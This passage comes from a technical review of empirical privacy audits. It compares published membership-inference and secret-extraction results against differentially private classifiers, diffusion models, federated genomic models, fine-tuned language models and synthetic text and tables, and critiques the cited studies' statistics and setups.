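At a sigma of 0.01, epsilon is above 100,000 for Location and above a million for the other three datasets. At 0.1, it is still in the thousands or higher. Epsilons this large give no useful privacy guarantee, yet on CIFAR-10 the smallest amount of noise cut the attack's success by more than two thirds and lowered accuracy by less than five points.

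Most of the attack's accusations are still correct, however. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, a TPR of 4.9% at an FPR of 1% means that 83% of the people it accuses are members, compared with 94% without noise. The noise protects most of the members whom the attacker could have identified without it, but it does much less for the rest.

Only a sigma of 1.0 gives a meaningful guarantee, with epsilons between 5.7 and 8.9. At that setting, every attack comes within half a percentage point of random guessing, although the guarantee allows much stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, epsilon is 6.7 at a delta of 0.000033. A Gaussian mechanism with those values allows a true positive rate of about 21% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best attack reached 1.3%.

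The loss of accuracy explains part of this result. The Location model fell from 66% to 7% accuracy and the CIFAR-100 model from 40% to 9%, and models that have learned so little can't leak much. The Purchase model kept most of its accuracy, but it had hardly leaked anything before the noise was added. No meaningful epsilon both removed a large leak and kept the model close to its original accuracy on any of the four datasets.

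The strongest attack also changed as the noise increased. At a sigma of 1.0, RMIA had the highest TPR on all four datasets, while LiRA was at or near the 1% that random guessing achieves. Brännvall attributes this to heavy noise leaving too little signal to estimate a separate curve for each record, which is also why the simpler attacks do better when the attacker has few shadow models. An auditor who runs only LiRA on a heavily noised model may therefore record chance performance when another attack would still detect some leakage.

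A sigma of 1.0 does not always reduce attacks to chance. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, attacked a network that predicts the electricity use of Portuguese households. Their strongest attack in this experiment uses a second neural network that learns from shadow models to recognise members by comparing each forecast with the actual electricity use. They also adapted LiRA to combine several measures of forecast error. The table gives the TPR of both attacks at an FPR of 0.1%.

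| Training | Learned attack | Adapted LiRA | Mean absolute forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 3.32% | 0.089 |
| Clipping, no noise | 5.69% | 3.02% | 0.092 |
| Sigma 0.2 | 5.71% | 2.85% | 0.094 |
| Sigma 0.8 | 4.91% | 1.91% | 0.098 |
| Sigma 1.0 | 3.26% | 1.88% | 0.105 |

At a sigma of 1.0, the learned attack still found members 33 times as often as random guessing would, and forecast errors were 19% larger. The smaller differences in the table mean little because this attack's TPR on the same kind of model varied by about 3.5 percentage points between runs in the main experiments.

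Johansson and colleagues do not state an epsilon, and their privacy unit would make one hard to interpret. They cut each household's record into 14,881 overlapping windows of 120 hours, so a single hourly reading can appear in up to 120 training examples, but DP-SGD limits only the influence of each individual window. Every member window also came from a household in the training set, and every non-member window from a household outside it. An attacker could therefore succeed by recognising the household, whose patterns the model had already learned from thousands of other windows.

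Their attacks identified whole households much more easily than single windows. Against a model trained without noise, the learned attack found 6.7% of windows at an FPR of 0.1%. When it combined all the windows of each household, it found 65% of households with no false positives. Against a model trained on brain recordings, LiRA found 7.4% of windows at the same FPR and every patient. Johansson and colleagues attacked the models trained with noise using single windows only, so households probably have weaker protection than the table shows for windows.

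### Image generators

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the random noise added to training images. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, worked out that a network that predicted the noise perfectly on a finite training set would reconstruct any noisy input as a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on the images closest to the input.

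This result gives an attacker two signals. The first is the distance between a candidate image and the model's reconstruction of it. The attacker submits a slightly noisy copy of the candidate and calculates the reconstruction from the model's prediction. If the candidate was a training image, it dominates the average, and the reconstruction lands very close to it. The reconstruction of a non-member can also land close if the image sits in the middle of a dense cluster of similar training images. The attacker detects such cases with the second signal, an estimate of how widely the contributing images are spread. The attacker needs to query the noise-prediction network directly, but does not need its weights or any shadow models. Labelled examples of members and non-members help to set the threshold.

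On a CIFAR-10 model trained without differential privacy, DIME found 47% of members at an FPR of 1% with 11 queries per image, compared with 17% for the best earlier attack. Do and Alabi then trained four models on 1,000 face photographs from the CelebA dataset, one without privacy and three with DP-SGD. No person had photographs both inside and outside the training set. In the table, an AUC of 50% means the attack does no better than guessing. The last column gives the highest TPR that a Gaussian mechanism with the same epsilon and a delta of 0.00001 would allow.

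| Epsilon | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest TPR the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 4 | 51.5% | 1.2% | 8% |
| 10 | 52.9% | 0.8% | 37% |
| No privacy | 86.9% | 22.4% | no limit |

Four earlier attacks did no better on the private models, with AUCs between 48% and 52% and TPRs of at most 1.8%. Do and Alabi conclude that DP-SGD remains an effective defence even against a much stronger attack. The results support this for these three models, but the test used only 500 member photographs. A TPR of 1% corresponds to five photographs, and the differences between the three epsilons are within the noise.

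The larger uncertainty is whether the private models could still generate faces. Do and Alabi report no measure of image quality for them, and 1,000 photographs is a very small training set for a generator even without noise. If the private models learned almost nothing, any attack would fail on them. The experiment also tests nothing between an epsilon of 10 and the unprotected model, a range where Brännvall's classifiers suggest much of the useful trade-off lies.

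### The NIST genomics exercise

These researchers all designed their own tests, but in 2025 NIST ran an exercise in which the organisers trained the models, participants attacked them, and the organisers scored the answers. The exercise used federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each one trains on its own records and sends the resulting model to a central server, which combines the models. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the membership part of the exercise and the attack that scored highest overall.

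The task was to predict the seed-coat colour of soybean plants, in four categories, from 125,767 gene variants per plant. A second scenario used dog breeds as a stand-in for human genomic data. The organisers divided the soybean records into five parts, gave four of them to four simulated organisations, called clients, and kept the fifth out of training. Each client trained three models for 100 passes through its data:

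- one without differential privacy
- one with an epsilon of 200
- one with an epsilon of 10

Both private versions clipped gradients at a length of 2 and used a delta of 0.00001.

The attacker played a malicious central server that could submit any record to a client's model and see the predicted probabilities. For each client, the attacker also had a set of "relevant" records, some of which were in the training data, and a set of "external" records that were certainly not. These sets were small, with 95 relevant and 83 external records in the largest and 23 and 20 in the smallest. The attacker then received 73 new records and had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each one.

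The full LiRA attack was not possible because 95 records are far too few to train reliable shadow models. De Carvalho Bertoli instead built a combined attack, which assumed that one of the four clients secretly cooperated with the server and revealed which records it had used.

1. For each client, seven standard classifiers, including a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network, learned to separate relevant from external records using the model's predicted probabilities and the true colour. These labels were poor, since only 13 of the cooperating client's 23 relevant records were really members.
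2. An eighth classifier learned how to combine the seven scores with the model's loss. It trained on the cooperating client, whose true membership the attacker knew.
3. The attacker adjusted the eighth classifier for each other client, using that client's external records as known non-members.
4. The attacker assigned a record to the client with the highest score, but only if that score was high for that client and at least 50% above the average across clients. Otherwise the record counted as a non-member.

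The table shows the share of the 73 records that each method assigned correctly. Random assignment would get about 26%, or 19 records.

| Model | Combined attack | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 53.4% (39 records) | 30.1% (22 records) |
| Epsilon 200 | 38.4% (28 records) | 28.8% (21 records) |
| Epsilon 10 | 24.7% (18 records) | 27.4% (20 records) |

Without differential privacy, the combined attack was clearly better than the rest. At an epsilon of 200, it beat the next method by seven records, which could easily be luck. Its lead over random assignment is more convincing, because random assignment would get 28 or more records right only 1% to 2% of the time. At an epsilon of 10, no method did meaningfully better than chance.

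Part of the drop between the first two rows may come from differences other than noise. The private models used a different optimiser, and they replaced the usual normalisation layer because it mixes information between examples, which breaks the privacy proof. The models at epsilon 200 and 10 share the same design, so comparing them isolates the effect of noise better.

### Why the combined attack still worked at an epsilon of 200

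Accuracy over 73 records gives little information about how well the attack identifies members with confidence, so de Carvalho Bertoli also measured how many members it found at a low false positive rate. Only the cooperating client had complete labels, with 13 members and 103 non-members. De Carvalho Bertoli compared the attack with a simplified LiRA that uses only the loss and estimates its spread from the external records instead of from shadow models. The table shows how many of the 13 members each attack found.

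| Model | Combined, at most 1 false accusation | Simplified LiRA, at most 1 | Combined, at most 3 | Simplified LiRA, at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Epsilon 200 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Epsilon 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without noise, the loss alone was the better signal, but at an epsilon of 200 it was almost useless. De Carvalho Bertoli attributes this to the noise shifting and widening the range of losses for both members and non-members, so that a single threshold no longer separates them. The seven classifiers all receive the same noisy probabilities but use them differently. A decision tree splits them into blocks, a nearest-neighbour method uses similar records, and a logistic regression draws one boundary through all of them. Their mistakes therefore partly differ, and a classifier that combines them can recover a signal that each one has mostly lost.

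This explanation is plausible, but de Carvalho Bertoli did not test it by removing classifiers one at a time. A simpler possibility is that the combined attack did better because it had more information. It used the probabilities for all four colours and was trained on records with known membership, while the simplified LiRA had one number per record and no examples of members. A full LiRA with shadow models might not have failed in the same way. The results do show that one failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since an auditor who had used only the loss would have reported no confident detections at an epsilon of 200.

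The samples are too small to measure the size of the leak, since each member changes the TPR by nearly eight points. If these results, four of 13 members and one of 103 non-members, came from a canary audit, the empirical epsilon would be only about 0.9. The zeros in the last row are equally uncertain, because an attack that finds 20% of members would find none of 13 about one time in twenty.

The setting also favours the attacker in some ways. With so many gene variants and so few plants, a network can easily memorise its training records, and 100 passes through the data make this more likely. Real federated systems usually train for far fewer passes before each exchange with the server. A hospital's model with fewer inputs and more patients might leak less at the same epsilon.

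De Carvalho Bertoli simulated the complete federated system to measure how the noise affects accuracy, using 50 rounds of exchange and 1, 5 or 20 local passes per round. Without privacy, accuracy reached about 93%. At an epsilon of 200, it was 83–85% with 1 or 5 passes and 79.8% with 20. At an epsilon of 10, it was between 16% and 47%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The simulation split the data evenly between the clients. Real organisations could not expect an even split, so they would probably lose more accuracy.

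Training with an epsilon of 10 stopped every attack, but the resulting model worked too poorly to be useful. The alternative was a fairly accurate model that leaked a little to the best attack. The organisers did not provide a model with an epsilon between 10 and 200, where a developer would look for a compromise.

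## What do attacks find in language models?

Unlike classifiers, language models can leak a training record by printing it, like the credit card number in the earlier example. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a large body of mostly public text, called pretraining data, and continue training it on their own records, which is called fine-tuning. Many use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many.

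### Scoring a text and completing a secret

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives its likelihood. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the passages in the training data, so an auditor can use it to test for membership. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score each canary c by

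s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pretrained model)

The subtraction corrects for passages that are likely under any model, such as a bland sentence about a meeting. Unseen passages also become more likely as the model learns the dataset's style, so the auditor compares the inserted canaries with withheld ones of the same type. The Google team then estimates mu from the true and false positive rates at every threshold with at least 30 canaries on each side, and reports the highest value. This estimate runs slightly high and is not a certified lower bound. With 3,000 canaries in each group, it cannot exceed 7.17, the value it takes when the two groups are perfectly separated.

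The other measure is completion, in which the attacker knows the start of a record and has the model write the rest. In the Google tests, the model receives the first 50 tokens of a canary and writes the next 10, always choosing the most likely token. An attempt succeeds if the result is within a few edits of the real ending. The auditors subtract the number of successes on withheld canaries, because a model can predict some endings from ordinary language patterns.

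For short secrets, auditors often calculate exposure, which can detect a secret that the model has partly learned but does not print. They rank all the possible secrets by likelihood and compute

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A code that ranks first among them has an exposure of 13.3, and one that ranks 100th has 6.6. If the model contains no information about the code, exposure averages about 1.4.

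A membership score can show that a model has retained something about its training data without showing which secrets an outsider could recover. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) used a recent membership attack that distinguished members from non-members with an AUC above 96% on several models trained without privacy. They then tested, among members only and in a related set of models without noise, whether the attack gave higher scores to the secrets that the models would print. Its AUC was 54%, close to guessing, compared with 69% for the plain loss.

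### Why the choice of canary decides the outcome

A text canary has to be unusual enough to leave a recognisable trace, but the model must still be able to learn it. Mitchell and colleagues generate canaries by asking a language model to write a plausible email from an American energy company around 2000, and raising the temperature so that the model picks unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails read normally, and at 3 they look almost like random tokens. The prompt needs only a general description of the private data, so creating the canaries uses no privacy budget, and the auditor can read and repeat them freely.

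They compared these canaries with five other types:

- tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary
- real emails kept out of training
- the first half of a real email followed by a generated second half
- a pair of rare tokens repeated 30 times
- a template filled with invented names, addresses and phone numbers

Researchers inserted canaries into the Enron corpus, about half a million emails that US regulators made public. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on this data using LoRA at rank 64 and no differential privacy. High-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership signal. For completion, canaries with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 outperformed every other type, since a model is more likely to write text to which it already assigns a fairly high probability.

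The best temperature depended on how much the model could learn. In a 1-billion-parameter model with ten copies of each canary, temperatures of 0.8 to 1 worked best at LoRA rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When all the parameters were trainable, the audit separated the two groups perfectly at every temperature above 1 and with random tokens. An auditor who tested a small LoRA adapter with random tokens would measure little leakage, largely because the adapter cannot store them.

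The most effective type of canary can depend on the setting. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted canaries while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch. The model memorised rare-token canaries most easily, followed by model-generated text and then random tokens, the same order that Panda and colleagues reported earlier in 2025. Rare-token canaries may have done worse in the Google tests because LoRA changes only a few parameters, whereas pretraining changes all of them, but the canaries and the measures also differed.

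The Google researchers recommend auditing the same training run that produces the final model, so strong canaries also affect the model that the developer wants to release. At ten copies each, the canaries replaced 6.4% of the training data, and many copies of high-temperature canaries raised the model's loss on real emails. The researchers used this many canaries to get clear measurements and expect developers to use fewer.

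### How the canary appears in training

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) kept the secret the same and changed how the training data presented it. They fine-tuned models without differential privacy on ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions to a bank. Each canary example paired an input, such as a customer's question, with a target answer that included a four-digit reference code. In one version the input also contained the code, and in the other a blank replaced it. They then tested whether the model could supply the code when the input did not show it.

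With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the training input showed the code. When the code was left blank, the median reached the maximum of 13.3 by the 16th appearance. A model that can see the code learns to copy it from the input. When the auditors put a different code in the input, the model that had been trained with the code visible copied the new one every time. It had printed the correct code throughout training without learning which customer the code belonged to.

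Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared. The researchers inserted each canary eight times into the first, middle or last fifth of training. The learning rate sets the size of each update. When it was constant, the median exposure rose from 3.7 for canaries in the first fifth to 8.7 in the middle and 13.3 in the last. When it fell towards zero during training, the median dropped from 8.8 to 8.2 to 1.3, since late updates hardly changed the model.

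Exposure also depended on the other canaries in the run. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.3 when some canaries appeared more often. In the one-run audits described earlier, canaries could make each other harder to detect, but here they made each other easier to recover. The frequent canaries may have taught the model that such records end in a code it has to remember, so it needed fewer examples of each new code. Whatever the cause, an audit with hundreds of similar canaries may overstate the risk to a lone secret.

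Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low extraction under one protocol is weak evidence of low risk under another. An auditor therefore has to test sensitive values in the way they appear in the real dataset. Training a model to summarise hospital notes, with the patient's number in both the note and the summary, resembles the first version of the experiment. Training a model to write letters containing details missing from the prompt resembles the second, and puts patients at much greater risk.

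All of these audits require inserting records before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that are already in the training data, such as file hashes and shortened web links. RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, contains 16,989 of them. The auditor generates new strings in the same format and checks whether the model ranks the real one above them. This avoids the mismatch between members and non-members that can distort tests of a finished model. But the auditor cannot choose how often or where a string occurs, and testing a hash that appears on many pages gives little evidence about a sentence that appears once.

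### Training with almost no noise

Mitchell and colleagues also tested their canaries on a model trained with DP-SGD, using a noise multiplier of only 1/256. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B with LoRA at rank 64, inserted each canary once and clipped gradients to a norm of 1. Training ran for about 2,700 steps, until the model predicted unseen emails as well as one trained without differential privacy.

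If a canary took part in every step, which is the worst possible draw, mu would be √2,700 × 256, or about 13,000. With random sampling, an example takes part about five times on average, which gives a more realistic estimate of √5 × 256, or about 572. Neither figure is useful as a guarantee, because a mu of 6.2 already allows an almost perfect attack.

The researchers treat an estimated mu above 1.35 as concerning. At that level, an attacker can find 75% of members with an FPR of 25%, or about 4% of members with an FPR of 0.1%. Only their own canaries exceeded 1.35. An auditor using random tokens, real emails, half-generated emails, rare pairs or filled templates would have found no reason for concern. They also compared models after about half as many steps, with and without the noise. The noise greatly reduced memorisation, and only canaries with temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 remained above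 1.35.

The geometry of the noise probably explains part of the large gap between an estimate of this size and 572. If the adapter has four million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 1/256 in each one has a total length of about 2,000/256, nearly eight times the longest contribution any example can make. An attacker who sees every gradient and knows the canary's direction can ignore the noise in all other directions, which is harder for an attacker who has only the finished model and its likelihoods.

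In this experiment, a tiny amount of noise helped a great deal against the attack that the researchers ran. It didn't worsen the final loss, although training took longer. But a better set of canaries changed the result on the same model from reassuring to concerning, and the proof doesn't rule out a worse result from a still better attack.

### Epsilons between 3 and 8

Noor and colleagues tested much stronger privacy settings. They fine-tuned four models with one or two billion parameters on 75,000 examples of classifying news, making logical inferences and detecting personal data. They mixed in 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The input held the text before the secret, and the model had to supply the secret. This setup resembles the blank-code version of the OpenAI experiment, which produces the most memorisation.

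The table shows the share of secrets that the models printed when the attacker typed the preceding text.

| Model | No privacy, 10 copies | No privacy, 50 copies | Clipping only, 10 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | Epsilon 5, up to 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 100% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 62% | 0.3% | 83% | 0% |
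| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 46% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

At an epsilon of 5, no model printed a secret in 9,600 attempts, or when the attacker drew ten random completions for each one. A separate test at epsilons of 3, 5 and 8 also extracted nothing, and the AUC of the membership attack was about 50% at all three. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in two models but did not stop it. Gemma-3-1B printed more secrets at 50 copies with clipping than without it.

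The guarantee cannot explain the result at 50 copies. It protects one example, and for a secret that appears in 50 examples, the simplest calculation raises epsilon from 5 to 250. As with the classifiers, the noise gave more protection against these attacks than the proof guarantees.

Some of that protection came from models that had learned little. With a shared set of training settings, LLaMA's accuracy on the inference task fell from 79% to 47% at an epsilon of 5, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Gemma-2-2B did much better in the separate test, which used settings chosen for each model. At an epsilon of 8, its accuracy on inference was 80%, compared with 87% without privacy, and its F1 score for finding personal data, which combines precision and recall, was 96% instead of 99.5%. It still printed none of the secrets, while the unprotected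 version printed 94% of those with ten copies.

The near-chance membership result is less informative. Noor and colleagues report an AUC averaged over all 800 secrets rather than the TPR at a low FPR, so a few exposed secrets could go unnoticed. For LLaMA at an epsilon of 5, the AUC was 45% in the shared-settings experiment and varied little between three runs. With groups of this size, chance alone would seldom move it so far below 50%. The members were probably a little harder to predict than the comparison records to begin with, which could mask a leak of similar size.

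The Google canaries may also understate leakage, because they were ordinary contact details in ordinary sentences, and Noor and colleagues did not search for text that the models would memorise most easily. A stronger canary might show some leakage at an epsilon of 8. But it would have to be much stronger to show leakage close to that of the unprotected models, given how much even a sigma of 1/256 reduced memorisation.

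Starting from a privately pretrained model did not protect the secrets either. VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, printed the fewest secrets under the shared settings. But with settings tuned for it and no differential privacy during fine-tuning, it printed 96% of the secrets that had ten copies.

### The same epsilon with different hyperparameters

Epsilon depends on the combination of the noise multiplier and the number of steps, and the learning rate does not affect it, so a developer can reach the same epsilon with many different settings. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting models memorise to different degrees, and they gave this spread the same name as the paper.

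They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 33,000 Enron emails and Llama-2 models on TOFU, a collection of profiles of invented authors, at epsilons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. For each epsilon, they tried up to 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise to keep the guarantee the same. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on the task, to exclude those that were private only because they had learned nothing.

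For the emails, they searched for the shortest prompt that makes the model print a secret, such as a signature with a phone number, and divided the secret's length by the prompt's length. For example, a 10-token prompt that produces a 30-token secret gives a ratio of 3. For the author profiles, they asked the model which genre an author writes in and checked whether its answer contained the correct genre.

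At an epsilon of 8, some versions of Llama-2 7B named the correct genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for almost none. All the versions had the same privacy guarantee and were useful at the task. The spread between versions grew with epsilon, model size, dataset size, and the number of records that repeated a secret. Changing the hyperparameters had a much larger effect than changing the random seed.

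The 80% result came from a version of the dataset that the researchers had expanded fourfold by paraphrasing. Several records in that version state each author's genre, but the guarantee covers only one record at a time, so the effective epsilon for the genre is well above 8. This helps explain how leakage could be so high, but not why it was so low in other models trained on the same records.

Regression analysis linked all three settings to memorisation. On the emails, the coefficient was 0.13 for the logarithm of the batch size, 0.37 for the number of steps and 0.51 for the learning rate. The usual advice for getting an accurate private model is to increase all three, so part of the gain in accuracy comes with more memorisation that epsilon does not register. Hu and colleagues derived rules for comparing two models with the same epsilon:

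- If one model has no setting higher than the other's and at least one lower, prefer it.
- If batch size times steps is equal and so is the learning rate, prefer the larger batch with fewer steps.
- If batch size times steps times learning rate is equal, prefer the lower learning rate.

To choose from a pool of models that are accurate enough, the developer applies the last rule, then the second, then the first, discarding models at each step. If several remain, the developer takes the least accurate one. In the experiments, the chosen models memorised much less than the most accurate model did, and the procedure also worked better than taking the least accurate model in the pool. It takes little compute because it doesn't require measuring memorisation, but the rules come from regressions on two datasets and may fail on others.

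Hu and colleagues tested whether the spread arises because the models have different true epsilons, all below the proved one. True epsilons could differ because an attacker who sees only the finished model learns less from some training runs than from others. The team audited the models with rare-token canaries and found that the audited epsilon varied, but its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.13, close to none. The audited epsilon was closely related to how well the model had learned the task, whereas memorisation was not. Either the audit was too weak to measure the true epsilon, or the true epsilon does not determine how readily a model outputs a secret. Until researchers know which, a canary audit cannot replace a direct test of the secrets a developer cares about.

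The result also undermines a common way of setting a standard. Suppose a regulator tests one model with an epsilon of 8, finds no leakage and approves every model with an epsilon of 8 or less. Another developer could train for longer with a higher learning rate, stay within that limit and release a model that outputs secrets from its training data.

### Adaptation method and similarity to the pretraining data

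Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared four ways of adapting a model privately: training all its parameters, training only the last layer (the head), LoRA, and prefix tuning, which trains artificial inputs placed in front of the text. Their main model was Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data are public, so they could choose some datasets close to those data (books, code and Enron emails) and others far from them (summarised chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles).

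They attacked each model with RMIA and one shadow model. The table shows the average AUC.

| Method | Distant data, epsilon 8 | Close data, epsilon 8 | Distant data, epsilon 0.1 | Close data, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 63% | 90% | 62% | 58% |
| LoRA | 64% | 71% | 58% | 52% |
| All parameters | 77% | 80% | 59% | 75% |
| Head only | 87% | 70% | 66% | 71% |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data close to the pretraining data leak more at the same epsilon, and that LoRA protects most consistently. Similarity seems to matter more than overlap, since text the model had already seen in pretraining leaked no more than new text from the same source. At an epsilon of 8, data close to the pretraining data leak more under three of the four methods, but less when only the head is trained.

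These AUCs are too high to be a straightforward measure of leakage, however. At an epsilon of 0.1, differential privacy limits the AUC to about 52.5%, the same ceiling as for balanced accuracy, and almost every figure in the last two columns exceeds it. At an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 0.00001, a Gaussian mechanism allows at most about 88%, yet one result for the head reached 98%. Either the training software gave less protection than claimed, or something in the test helped the attacker. The shadow model trained on another part of the same dataset, and if that part supplied the non-members, its memorization of them could help separate members from non-members. Related passages from one book could also have ended up on the same side of the split, in which case the attack detected the book rather than the passage.

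A weaker attack, which uses the original pretrained model for comparison instead of a shadow model, stayed within the limits of the privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 8, its average AUC was 51% on the distant data and 55% on the close data, and at 0.1 it was 51% on both. Similarity therefore still has an effect under this attack, but a small one. Marek and colleagues recommend very small epsilons, for example below 0.1, for practical protection. That advice depends mostly on the stronger attack, whose results exceeded the guarantee's limits, so it needs support from a test whose results stay within them.

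Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable when the models are equally useful. On code, a LoRA model and a model with all parameters trained had the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but the attack's AUC was 60% for the LoRA model and 83% for the fully trained one. The settings chosen for a run mattered as much as the method, though. For LoRA on German Wikipedia at an epsilon of 8, the AUC was 59% in the main comparison and 77% in a run from the hyperparameter search. Hu and colleagues describe this kind of spread.

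Results on extraction are harder to use. At an epsilon of 0.1, the canaries had an average exposure of 1.44, which is what random ranking gives. At weaker privacy settings, Marek and colleagues call prefix tuning the method most vulnerable to extraction in their results section but the least vulnerable in their discussion.

### Synthetic text

Some developers keep their fine-tuned model private and release only synthetic text that it has written, so an attacker cannot read the model's likelihoods. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) proposed two attacks for this situation, which Mitchell and colleagues describe. One measures how similar a canary is to the closest synthetic texts. The other estimates how likely the canary is from counts of adjacent token pairs in the synthetic text. The second attack worked better, which suggests that a training record influences the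 synthetic text without reappearing as a recognisable copy.

Mitchell and colleagues extended that idea by fine-tuning a second language model on the synthetic text. If a canary has slightly changed the choice of words across thousands of texts, the second model learns all of these small changes and assigns the canary a higher probability than it assigns to an unseen canary.

1. The auditor fine-tunes a model on the private emails and the inserted canaries.
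2. The model writes 100,000 synthetic emails.
3. The auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on those emails, in five passes.
4. The auditor scores the inserted and withheld canaries with this second model, exactly as in an audit of the first.

This attack was much stronger than counting token pairs for every type of canary. It could also complete some canaries, most often those written at a temperature of 0.8, although the attacker had seen only synthetic emails. The comparison is not quite fair to the earlier method, because Meeus and colleagues calibrate their attack with several synthetic datasets from models trained on different canaries. The Google team gave both attacks only one dataset, which is realistic for a single release. The team also reported the highest mu that the second model reached at any point in its training, which favours their attack.

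Releasing only the text protected people to some extent. In every comparison with ten copies of each canary, an attacker with the synthetic emails did clearly worse than one with the model. But these generators had no differential privacy, and the test with a sigma of 1/256 covered only the model, so the experiments do not show how much a little noise would help when only synthetic text is released.

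Private Evolution does not train on private records. A server uses a public language model to write candidate texts and sends them to users' devices. Each device votes for the candidates closest to its own records, and the server receives the vote counts with noise added. The server then keeps the most popular candidates and uses the language model to write variations on them. The guarantee is user-level. Aketi and colleagues audited a single round with a proved epsilon of 1.695, on tweets and on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses.

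Their attacker is the server, which follows the protocol but may choose the candidates. It replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidates with probes close to one known user's records, then checks whether the votes for the probes rise. The table gives the lower bounds on epsilon.

| Probes | Yelp reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None, original candidates only | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Exact copies of the user's texts | 0.37 | 0.36 |
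| Best paraphrases of the user's texts | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Random strings, for an artificial user whose records are also random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

Real users write similar texts, so other people also vote for the probes, which hides the target's votes. Hardly anyone else's records resemble the artificial user's random strings, so that user's votes are easier to detect. The measured leakage was at most about 40% of the proved epsilon for somebody who writes ordinary reviews, but about two thirds for a user with very unusual records. An attacker who sees only the final synthetic text would know less than this server does. With an epsilon this small, the proof already limits every attack to modest success, and the audit provides no evidence about Private Evolution with a large epsilon.

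## What do attacks find in synthetic tables?

Someone attacking a synthetic table usually knows the quasi-identifiers of a person in the original data, such as their age, sex and education, and uses the published table to try to infer the rest of that person's row.

In this setting the attacker never sees the generator, its settings or anyone else's real record. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "no-box" attacker. Other researchers call this attacker "black-box", but they also use that term for auditors who know the entire original dataset, so two "black-box" results may not be comparable.

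### Filling in the missing columns

The basic attack treats the synthetic table as ordinary training data.

1. The attacker picks a hidden column, such as income, and trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict it from the quasi-identifiers.
2. The attacker enters the target's real quasi-identifiers and takes the prediction as the guess.
3. The attacker repeats this for every other hidden column.

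The classifier learns general patterns, for instance that married graduates in their fifties often have high incomes, and applies them to the target. No step searches for the target's own row.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) compared fourteen attacks, many of them versions of this procedure with different classifiers. The strongest on average, CoBP-RA, starts with a random forest's guesses (a random forest is a classifier that averages many decision trees) and uses the guesses about some attributes to correct the guesses about others. For example, the forest might predict with high confidence that the target is a farmer, but with low confidence how many hours they work. If the farmers among the synthetic people most similar to the target often work 60 hours, the attack moves its guess towards 60.

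The researchers ran the attacks on tables from thirteen methods. Six were differentially private synthesisers: MST, AIM, PrivBayes, PrivSyn, MWEM-PGM and PrivateGSD. Five were generators without differential privacy, including TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables. The other two were older methods that publish altered real records. Cell suppression deletes the records of people whose quasi-identifiers are too rare and releases the rest unchanged, and rank swapping exchanges some values between similar people. The five datasets covered US census incomes, the 1940 census in Arizona, Californian housing, American businesses and a health survey on diabetes. The researchers did not run every attack on every combination of method and dataset.

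### A score that rewards rare values

Plain accuracy would overstate the success of an attacker who always guesses the most common value. If 90 people out of 100 do not have diabetes, guessing "no" for everybody is right 90% of the time and reveals nothing. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock therefore weight each correct guess by n/count, where n is the number of people and count is the number who share the true value. The score is the total weight of the correct guesses as a percentage of the maximum possible weight.

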